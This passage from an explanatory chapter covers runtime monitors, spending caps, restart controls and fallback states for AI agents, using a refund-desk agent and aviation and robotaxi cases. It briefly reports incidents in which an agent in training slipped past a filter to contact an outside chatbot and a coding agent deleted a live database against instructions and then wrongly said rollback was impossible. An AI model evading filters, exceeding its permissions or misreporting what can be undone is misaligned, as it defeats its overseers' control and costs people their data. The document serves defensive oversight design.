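Engineers who control aircraft and industrial plants face a harder version of this problem, because a plane can't stop in midair. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed an influential answer in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). His *Simplex* architecture has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching from the complex one to the simple one. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral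 dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow program sorts correctly, but they can't prove that the fast one does. They run the fast program with a time limit, inside software that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. If it misses the time limit, or if a quick check finds the list out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, even if it is a person.

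This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. For a flight controller, software often can't determine whether a command is correct, but it may still be able to determine whether the aircraft would remain in a condition from which the simple controller could recover. Sha's rule rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside those conditions and allows all others. In his Boeing 777 example, the advanced controller should keep the plane within the range that a second controller, based on the older and well-understood 747, can handle.

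*Certified Control* (2021) calls the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover the *recovery region*, and its boundary is the point at which control switches. The boundary has to come well before the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule yet but can no longer avoid a crash. If d is the distance to the wall and a is the strongest braking the car can manage, the highest speed from which it can stop is:

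v = √(2ad)

A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 14 metres before braking. The brakes must come on at least 62 metres from the wall, and earlier if the road may be wet.

The refund desk has a similar margin. The money already lost, plus the most the desk can pay out before a stop takes effect, must not exceed what the owner can tolerate. Unlike a car, which can measure its distance to a wall, the shop learns about its losses weeks later. The payment system therefore has to monitor total payouts, which it can measure immediately, even though most of them are legitimate.

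### Runtime assurance in aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. The plane dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, a family of methods, including Simplex, that check a controller's behaviour while it operates.

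The controller in this case was a person, but the method doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the controller. This is a large advantage for a shop whose supplier keeps replacing the model. The payment system's limits work the same way for every model, although a better-behaved model will reach them less often.

The technical standards organisation ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) accepts runtime assurance as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind a draft of the standard. In every condition where the complex function operates, engineers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is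 missing, they must build it or bar the complex function from operating in that condition. The monitor and recovery function must also meet the level of assurance normally required for the complex function's job.

Language agents often can't meet these conditions:

| What runtime assurance needs | F-16 | Refund agent | General office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that the monitor can measure | Position, speed and terrain | Amounts and accounts, but not whether a lamp is faulty | Often little of what matters |
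| A way to predict what happens next | Physics | Simple sums for payouts | Usually none |
| A recovery that works everywhere | Roll level and pull up | Pay nothing and wait for staff | Depends on what the agent has left half done |
| A monitor that the controller can't alter | Separate, verified components | The payment system | Doubtful if the agent can run code on the same machine |

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) similarly argue that AI components need external checks at runtime, but that correct behavior is hard to specify for general language-model agents, let alone check. The check may itself need AI, which they think should differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. The refund agent is an easier case because its most dangerous actions all pass through one payment system.

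Finding the recovery region is difficult even for machines that follow known equations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple approximations tend to be too cautious, so the safe controller takes over more often than necessary. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing backup designs set no deadline for bringing a system back on course.

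One way round the difficulty is to check the backup plan during operation. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one case study, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the checks rely on predicting where each aircraft will go, and nobody can predict a customer's next message that way.

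### Setting a threshold from a service level

Some brakes have no obvious threshold. Suppose the agent gives each refund a confidence score between 0 and 1, and software holds any refund that scores below a threshold. The agent will make too many wrongful refunds if the threshold is too low, and staff will have to decide almost everything if it is too high.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose the threshold from a target error rate. The shop needs a set of past requests for which staff have established the right decision, called the calibration set. For each possible threshold λ, it works out how often the agent would have been wrong, then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

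(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration cases, R(λ) is the average loss at that threshold, B is the largest loss that one case can cause, and α is the target. If the loss is 1 when the agent pays a refund it shouldn't have paid and 0 otherwise, then B is 1. With 999 cases, k wrongful payments and a target of 2%, the formula becomes (k + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.02, so the agent may make at most 19 wrongful payments.

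With some invented results, the choice looks like this:

| Lowest score at which the agent pays | Wrongful payments in 999 cases | (k + 1) / 1,000 | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 34 | 3.5% | No |
| 0.80 | 23 | 2.4% | No |
| 0.85 | 19 | 2.0% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 11 | 1.2% | Yes |

The shop chooses 0.85. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next request going wrong. If the next request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of ending in a wrongful payment is at most 20 in 1,000.

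A target of 2% would be far too high for the refund desk as a whole, since it allows 4,000 wrongful refunds a year. To use the method for the 1 in 10,000 limit, the shop would need at least 9,999 calibration cases with no wrongful payments, or 19,999 with one. Few shops have that many carefully checked decisions, so the method is more useful for less serious and more common mistakes, such as sending a customer the wrong form.

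The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each growth's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. An owner who wants to be fairly sure of meeting the target should calibrate to a stricter one.

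### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the next request are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If the share of unjustified requests rises from 5% to 20% and the agent still approves the same fraction of them, wrongful payments rise from 2% of requests to 8% at the same threshold. The formula does not detect this change, so the shop has to keep checking new requests and recalculate the threshold.

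A biased sample also breaks the assumption. If staff examine only the refunds that the brake held, the calibration set will contain none of the high-confidence mistakes that it let through. A new model can change what a score of 0.85 means, so each new model needs its own calibration.

The other assumption is *monotonicity*, which means that raising the threshold must never increase the loss on any case. Wrongful payments meet this assumption because a stricter threshold can only remove payments. But if the shop also counts each needless hand-over as a loss, a stricter threshold turns some correct payments into losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the original guarantee can fail badly when the loss is not monotone.

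Newer work relaxes this assumption, but the resulting guarantees can be looser. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly affects the choice. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) considers a choice among m fixed thresholds and finds that the error rate can exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). With 20 thresholds and 999 cases, that is about 5 percentage points before any constant factor, compared with a target of 2%. The shop would do better to control wrongful payments by the original method and limit hand-overs separately.

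### When most stops are false alarms

Even an accurate monitor will mostly stop harmless actions if violations are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is a violation, and the monitor stops 99% of violations and 1% of harmless actions. In 100,000 actions:

| | Violations | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Stopped | 99 | 999 |
| Let through | 1 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,098 stops, 99 are justified, or about 9%. The other 91% are false alarms.

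This monitor could still be worth using at the refund desk. If the agent would otherwise make 200 wrongful refunds a year, the monitor stops 198 of them. Staff would have to review 2,196 stopped refunds a year in total, about 9 per working day, which is manageable.

However, about ten of every eleven cases that staff review are harmless, so staff may start to approve cases out of habit. Since 2 wrongful refunds were already missed, staff can approve at most 18 of the other 198 if the shop is to stay within its limit of 20. They must therefore catch at least 180, or about 91%. The shop can measure how many they catch by adding known wrongful refunds to the queue. It can also show reviewers the reason for each stop and avoid judging them by how fast they clear the queue.

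Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. If the monitor stopped only 0.1% of harmless actions, about half of its stops would be justified. A second monitor could re-examine the stopped refunds before staff see them, but this adds little if both monitors make the same mistakes.

How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on what the brake does. Holding one refund takes a few minutes of somebody's time. If each of the 2,196 alarms shut down the whole desk for an hour, the desk would be closed for a quarter of the year. The shop should therefore hold a single refund when the signal is uncertain, and require much stronger evidence before stopping all refunds.

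One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch off the F-16's system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They also had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door can be set more cautiously, because someone it wrongly delays can take the stairs.

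### Do market halts calm sellers or hurry them?

People may also change their behaviour because they know a brake exists. Many stock exchanges halt all trading after a steep fall, to give investors time to think. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that a halt can instead make investors rush, because those who fear being locked in sell sooner and push prices towards the limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

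China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On two days in the first week, the index hit the second limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The regulator suspended the rule after four days.

American markets fared better in March 2020, when a fall of 7% halted trading for 15 minutes on four days. A working group of exchanges and market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading, but its members had helped to design and run the system, and we can't know how those days would have gone without the halts. Still, the next American limit was 13%, which left investors six percentage points of room after trading resumed, compared with two in China.

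The evidence is therefore mixed, and the gap between limits may matter as much as the halt. A shop could create a magnet effect by announcing that automatic refunds stop once the day's budget is spent, since customers would hurry to claim first. To discourage this rush, the shop can keep the threshold private and promise that requests held by a brake will keep their place in the queue.

### Brakes that developers set on themselves

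AI companies have also promised to stop their own work at certain limits. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

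The change has a serious argument behind it. If one company stops and its rivals don't, less careful developers may release the same dangerous models. But under the new rule the brake is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders can't rely on a pledge that the company may withdraw when keeping it would hurt its business.

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. On 20 July it discovered that its agents had probably played a role in the Hugging Face attack, which had ended a week earlier. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and according to its *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then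 paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved.

These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept the disadvantages of stopping. They also have the weaknesses of the refund desk's slower brake, because the July signal came from an attack that had already happened. OpenAI said it would end the September pause once it was confident it had additional safeguards. That leaves the reset to the company's judgement, with no published threshold that others could check.

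### Who may release or rewrite a brake

The refund agent should be easy to stop and harder to restart. Any employee at the desk should be able to stop payments without asking permission, since a mistaken stop only delays refunds by a few hours. Only a named manager should be able to restart them, after recording the cause of the stop. That manager should not be someone whose bonus depends on a low rate of hand-overs. The agent should have no access to the restart control.

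The same people shouldn't be able to avoid a restart decision by raising the threshold. Raising it from $5,000 an hour to $50,000 would have the same effect as switching the brake off. A looser limit should require the owner's approval as a new version of the contract, and the owner should never approve one while the brake is on. Tighter limits can take effect immediately.

The F-16's system lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, which seems to contradict this advice. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more. But a pilot who turns it off risks their own life, whereas a manager who restarts a faulty agent mostly risks other people's money. A pilot may also need to override a wrong manoeuvre within seconds, while a refund can be delayed.

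With about 550 requests arriving each day, the manager will soon face pressure to restart the system before anyone has found the cause. The specification can allow a partial restart, for example with refunds limited to $30 and staff checking each one before it is paid.

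## What the system falls back to when it cannot continue

After a brake stops the refund agent, no money goes out, open requests wait for staff, and customers learn that a person will answer. This safe state suits a refund desk because a late refund does little harm. Stopping can be much more dangerous elsewhere. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis that had stopped to wait for help blocked an ambulance and fire crews.

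### Choosing a safe state

To choose a safe state, the owner can list the conditions the system could end up in and ask who would suffer in each one, and for how long. Suppose the refund agent loses its connection to the payment records on a Saturday night:

| Possible state | Who suffers | For how long | Can the shop reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays nothing and requests wait | Customers who are owed money | Until the records return | Yes, the payment system can block the agent |
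| Staff decide the requests | Customers, slightly | A few hours per request | Not before Monday, and only if staff can see the records |
| The agent pays up to $30 without checking | The shop | Permanently, in most cases | Yes |
| The agent pays every request without checking | The shop | Permanently, in most cases | Yes |

The first state is the best choice for a weekend, but it does more harm the longer it lasts. European law generally gives an online shop 14 days to refund a customer who cancels a purchase, so a three-week queue could put the shop in breach. The specification should set how long the safe state may last and define what happens next.

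The last column matters because a system may be unable to reach its safe state from the point where it fails. If the connection drops just after the agent has ordered a payment, the money may already be gone. The shop needs a separate status, "payment unknown", and somebody has to check with the payment provider before anyone pays again. The agent also can't tell customers that a person will answer if the same fault has disabled the shop's email.

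Engineers call a system *fail-operational* if it has to keep working after a fault, at least in a reduced form. An infusion pump that delivers a drug to maintain blood pressure can harm a patient within minutes if it stops, so continuing at the last rate a clinician approved and sounding an alarm may be safer. If the pump delivers a strong painkiller, an overdose could stop the patient's breathing, so pausing may be safer. The same pump may need different safe states for different drugs.

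It is useful to compare how soon stopping would cause serious harm with how soon somebody could take over. A refund can wait for days and staff can take over within hours, so the agent can stop. With the pump, both times may be a few minutes, so the hospital can't rely on a nurse arriving in time.

### Failing closed and failing open

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* is to refuse anything not expressly permitted. Failing closed extends this principle to checks that break down. For example, if the refund agent can't tell whether the shop owes a customer money, the payment system holds the refund.

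The shop receives about 550 refund requests a day, and 5% of them are unjustified in the earlier example. If the agent paid every request while its checks were down, it would make about 27 wrongful refunds in a day, more than the budget of 20 for the whole year. Fraudsters would also have a reason to crash the checks.

An emergency call line should fail open. If software that screens out accidental calls from phones in people's pockets crashes, every call should go through. Dispatchers will lose time on silent calls, but somebody may die if every call is blocked. American mobile networks connect 911 calls from phones without a subscription for the same reason.

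An owner can compare the two policies by estimating the cost of each per request. If the average refund is $80, failing open costs the shop 5% of $80, or $4 per request. Failing closed delays the 95% of customers who have a valid claim, so it is the better policy if the delay costs each of them less than about $4.20. That is plausible for a delay of one day but less so for a month.

One system can need both fail-closed and fail-open policies. While payments fail closed, a customer's message that a heater has caught fire should still reach staff, even if the software that sorts messages is down.

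### Abstaining, escalating and asking

An agent that can't finish a request can fall back on Song's three default responses. It can *abstain* and say why the evidence falls short, *escalate* the decision to a person, or ask the customer to *clarify* the request. Each response needs a different next step:

| Response | Example | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The payment records are down | The records return and the agent tries again |
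| Escalate | The customer says the lamp burned her hand | A member of staff decides |
| Clarify | The customer bought two lamps and asks for a refund on "the lamp" | The customer says which one |

If the shop records all three as "unresolved", it can't tell whether it needs a better database, more staff or a clearer form. It may also send every such request to staff, although only the one about the burned hand needs their judgement.

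Escalation requires the software to stop before the action takes effect. In Song's design, the software saves its progress at that point and waits for a person to approve or refuse the action. Engineers then test that nothing takes effect before the person answers, and that the software behaves correctly after either answer.

The customer also has to see the right result. Song warns that a screen could show a green "Confirmed" card when the system behind it has reported insufficient evidence. The customer would then wait for money that nobody has agreed to send.

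### A missing record is not a zero

Abstaining depends on detecting that evidence is missing, and ordinary software can hide this. Song tested two versions of a small program that allocates electrical power to data centres. The program adds the spare capacity at two sites and reports a shortage if the total is too low. One version used a common programming shortcut that replaces a missing record with zero, and the other followed a contract that forbids this.

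| Site A | Site B | Demand | Version with the shortcut | Version with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kW | 500 kW | 1,300 kW | Allocates 1,300 kW | Allocates 1,300 kW |
| Record missing | 400 kW | 600 kW | Allocates 400 kW, reports a shortage of 200 kW | Reports insufficient evidence and names site A |
| 0 kW, verified | 400 kW | 600 kW | Allocates 400 kW, reports a shortage of 200 kW | Allocates 400 kW, reports a shortage of 200 kW |

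The shortcut gives the same answer in the second and third cases, although the shortage is real only in the third. In the second, site A might have had plenty of power, and a manager who believed the report could have turned away a customer or bought capacity for no reason.

This test did not involve a language model. It shows that conventional code can either preserve or erase the difference between "none" and "unknown" before the data reaches a model. It does not show how a language model would respond to a report of insufficient evidence.

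The contract version also has a drawback, because it withholds the 400 kW that site B could certainly supply. In a power emergency, an operator would probably prefer to be told that 400 kW is available now and that site A's contribution is unknown. An owner who wants such partial answers has to list them among the contract's acceptable outcomes.

Song labels every lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date, so that "none" is not confused with "unknown". An empty result is the hardest to interpret. If the refund agent searches for a bank dispute and finds none, there may be no dispute. But if disputes take two days to appear in the records, the agent can't rule out one filed yesterday. The contract has to specify which sources are complete enough for an empty result to count as a "no".

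### Cruise's pullover in October 2023

Automated vehicles are the best-documented test of whether stopping is safe. Their safe state is the *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, this risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran her over and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet before its software detected a problem with its movement and stopped it. She survived with severe injuries.

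The car moved because it was carrying out its fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled over or stayed where it was after a collision, depending on the type. It mistook this one for a side impact and pulled over. The software therefore chose its safe state using the same faulty perception of the scene that had made a safe state necessary.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them, even if that meant blocking the road. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged designers to keep cars moving, though he offers no direct evidence.

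Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles. It said the updated software would have kept the car still. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 0.6 and 6 such collisions over the 61.5 million miles that Waymo, a competitor, drove in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

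California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. A law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a regulator found that staff had failed to point out the dragging, but found no proof of intent to mislead. Cruise never regained the permit. The federal road safety regulator closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Cruise therefore never tested the new fallback for long on public roads without a driver.

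### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later, when they waited for help when they should have kept moving. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in traffic.

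During the power failure, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power failure.

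SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the Assembly's figure is for stops, and one car can stop many times. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so the Assembly's description is more likely to be right.

One car can sensibly ask for confirmation at a dark junction, but during the power failure many cars asked at once and too few people were available to answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the failure also disrupted mobile phone networks. This could have cut cars off from remote help altogether. Some stalled robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology research centre, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

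Waymo suspended its service that evening, sent its cars a command to park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It then began giving all its cars information about power failures so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also told city officials that it had trained more hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritize the most urgent problems.

New state rules followed in April 2026. Since July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. They must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive or remove it. They must explain how their cars reach a minimal risk condition and how the cars stop under control if they can't. Officials can close an area during an emergency, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations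 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The regulator can also limit a fleet's size.

The power failure was only one reason for these rules. The state had published a first draft in August 2024, and some of the emergency provisions come from a law passed that year. It is hard to judge whether companies could meet the 30-second limit in another citywide power failure, because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote staff it has per car.

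Waiting for a person would have helped after the Cruise collision, when any movement could injure someone. At a junction where the traffic lights were out, a car could usually follow the rules for a four-way stop, and waiting blocked the road. A specification should therefore set a fallback for each kind of failure and cover the case where every unit needs its fallback at once. For the refund agent, that means planning for a day when all 550 requests go to staff.

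### Releasing changes in stages

An owner can also limit the damage the system does before it falls back by using a *staged release*, in which a new version handles a small share of the work first. Suppose the shop's new model wrongly pays 1 request in 1,000, ten times the limit. It would make about 16 wrongful refunds a month if it handled every request, but only one or two if it handled a tenth of the requests.

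The small share also makes the fault harder to detect. A tenth of a month's requests is about 1,650. Even if staff checked every one, the chance of finding no wrongful refund would be 0.999¹⁶⁵⁰, or about 19%. A staged release therefore limits the loss reliably but may not reveal a fault of this size. The same check would almost certainly detect a model that wrongly paid 1 request in 100.

A *dry run* costs even less because the agent does everything except send the money. Staff then compare its decisions with their own. A dry run can't show how customers will react to the agent's messages, and a simulated payment system may never time out the way the real one does. Song therefore requires a limited live trial after any improvement seen in simulation.

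### The refund agent's worst day

Spending caps limit the loss from faults that testing misses. Suppose legitimate refunds come to $40,000 a day, spread evenly. A fast fault makes the agent pay two $200 refunds per second. A slow fault adds enough wrongful payments to bring the total to $4,900 an hour, just below the hourly limit. The table shows the most that could leave the account in 24 hours:

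| Cap on total payments | Fast fault | Slow fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | $34.6 million | $117,600 |
| $5,000 an hour, and payments resume automatically | $120,000 | $117,600 |
| $5,000 an hour, and a manager has to restart payments | $5,000 | $117,600 |
| The same, with a further cap of $60,000 a day | $5,000 | $60,000 |

The hourly cap stops the fast fault within about 13 seconds but never stops the slow one. The daily cap stops the slow fault after about 12 hours, by which time the system has wrongly paid out nearly $40,000 of the $60,000. Without the daily cap, the slow fault would cost the shop almost $78,000.

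Even the smallest loss in the table, $5,000, is too high for the shop's owner. It equals 25 wrongful refunds of $200, and the budget for the whole year is 20. The owner could lower the hourly cap, but honest customers might then trigger it every December. A limit of five refunds per minute would work better. It is about 14 times the normal rate, so customers would rarely reach it, and it would stop the fast fault after $1,000.

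### What an agent can undo

A cap limits how much the shop can lose, and reversing refunds recovers some of the loss. The shop can usually cancel a refund before the payment provider has processed it. After that, it has to ask the customer to send the money back, which a fraudster won't do.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests an undo rule for language-model agents that repair faults in cloud services. If an agent's repair makes the service worse, the system restores the earlier state and the agent tries something else. On two benchmarks, the system's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the undo rule, although the agents also differed in other ways.

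Undo suits this work because a server's settings can return to exactly what they were, provided nobody has changed them in the meantime. Many of the refund agent's actions are different:

| Action | What the shop can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent marks a request as refused | Reverse it completely, if the customer hasn't given up |
| The agent orders a refund that the provider hasn't processed | Cancel it |
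| The agent pays a fraudster | Try to recover the money |
| The agent sends a customer false information | Send a correction |
| The agent sends one customer's address to another | Apologise and report it, but the other customer has already seen it |

The shop should focus its advance checks on the actions near the bottom of this table. It can allow more freedom near the top, where mistakes are easy to fix.

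Rolling back to last week's model and prompt stops new errors of the same kind, but it doesn't recover any money. The shop also needs a list of every request the faulty version handled so that staff can review them. Song's method makes this list easier to compile because each trace records which release was in use.

An untested undo may not work, and the agent may be wrong about whether it will. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, despite instructions to make no changes. According to the agent, a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically. The shop should practise restoring an earlier version before it needs to, and never rely on the agent to say whether a restoration is possible.

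### Can people take over?

Most of these fallbacks hand the work to a person, who may be too busy, out of practice or too late in responding. The 80 requests a day that exceed the $200 limit already keep one full-time employee busy. If the agent stops completely, it would take about seven employees to handle 550 requests a day. With only one, a five-day stop would leave about 2,350 requests undecided, which is another 29 days of work for that employee on top of new requests.

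The shop can reduce this backlog by letting the agent go back to requests it abstained from only because the records were down. If the agent itself was at fault, staff have to decide the requests, so the shop needs an arrangement with former employees or an outside company in advance.

People also lose skills they stop using. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, but the drop is still a reason to follow the University of York's advice on regular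 practice.

Even a skilled person needs time to understand what is happening. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. An owner who plans for the average would leave the slowest drivers without enough time.

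A refund clerk has more time to take over, but still needs to see the customer's request, the records the agent used and the reason it stopped. The shop can keep staff in practice by having them decide 2% of ordinary requests. It can also switch the agent off for one afternoon every few months and measure how quickly the queue grows.

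## Delegation and chains of contracted systems

The shop could also divide the refund desk's work between three agents. One would look up the policy, another would decide the refund, and the third would write to the customer. If each agent keeps its contract on 90% of requests, all three together will probably do so less often. How much less depends on how often they fail on the same requests.

### Three agents at 90%

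Take 100 requests, with each agent failing on 10. If the failures never overlap, 30 requests go wrong and 70 go right. If all three agents fail on the same 10, then 90 go right. If the failures are independent, the agents jointly succeed on 0.9³, or 72.9%. For m agents with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the limits are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

The upper limit holds because the chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable agent. The lower limit holds because the share of requests on which at least one agent fails can't exceed the sum of the agents' failure rates.

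The lower limit is useless for unreliable parts, since it is zero for four agents that are each 75% reliable. But it works well when failures are rare, so the shop can divide its budget of 20 wrongful refunds between the lookup and the refund agent. If the lookup causes at most 5 a year and the refund agent at most 15, the total stays within 20 however the failures overlap.

Overlap matters much more when one agent reviews another's work. Suppose two agents each misjudge 1 request in 100:

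| | Requests that go wrong if both agents have to be right | Requests that go wrong only if both agents are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 3,980 a year | 20 a year |
| Failures always on the same requests | 2,000 a year | 2,000 a year |

A reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the refund agent's would bring the shop within its limit, while one that makes the same mistakes would catch none of them. The probability that both fail is q₁q₂ plus the covariance of their failures, where q₁ and q₂ are their failure rates. Overlapping failures therefore make a review less effective, although they make a chain more reliable when every system in it must succeed.

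### How often do two agents fail together?

Bhardwaj's first paper on agent contracts multiplied the agents' reliabilities, which assumes that the agents fail independently. In August 2026, he and two co-authors tested that assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 short retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In each pair, the first agent ran Mistral Small and handed its work to the second. Ordinary code scored both agents, so a language model's grading errors could not distort the comparison.

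| Model behind the second agent | Both failed, as a share of tasks on which either failed | Second agent failed, as a share of the first agent's failures |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90% | 92% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 74% | 97% |
| A model from another company | 79% | 87% |

The smaller model failed on half of all tasks, including nearly every task that the first agent failed. Its many additional failures lower its percentage in the first column, which makes it look like the best partner, but they don't make it a better reviewer.

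The researchers therefore also used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first succeeds. This measure depends less on how often each agent fails. It was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for the pairing with the smaller model and 107 for the pairing with the other company's model. Using a different model reduced the association, but choosing one from a different company had no consistent further effect. The researchers say they chose this measure after seeing the results.

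Some of the overlap could arise because a bad handover spoils the second agent's work. But the researchers found similar patterns in smaller experiments where the agents worked separately. The overlap between two agents whose model never changed also stayed the same when the researchers replaced a third agent. They couldn't separate the effect of a model's identity from that of its ability, because the replacement models differed in both.

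The paper's warning that the error from assuming independence "runs against the operator" is true for reviewers and backups but not for chains. A chain needs every agent to succeed, whereas a backup arrangement fails only if every agent fails. With two copies of one model, both agents succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% that multiplication predicts, and both failed on 36%, compared with a predicted 15%.

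Voting doesn't remove the problem either. In an illustration from the paper, three copies of a model are each right 61% of the time, and the majority decides. The vote would be right 66% of the time if their failures were independent, but only about 63% if the failures overlapped as they did in the experiments. The shop would pay for three agents to gain about two percentage points in accuracy over one.

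Mistral Small failed almost 40% of these tasks, so the percentages don't apply to a much better model. In a smaller test, the first agent ran Grok 4.5 and failed only 1.7% of the time. The second agent also failed all 33 tasks that Grok 4.5 got wrong, though these were only 29% of the tasks that at least one agent failed. An owner who wants a reviewer should measure how often both agents fail on the same requests from the shop.

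### A reliability floor without independence

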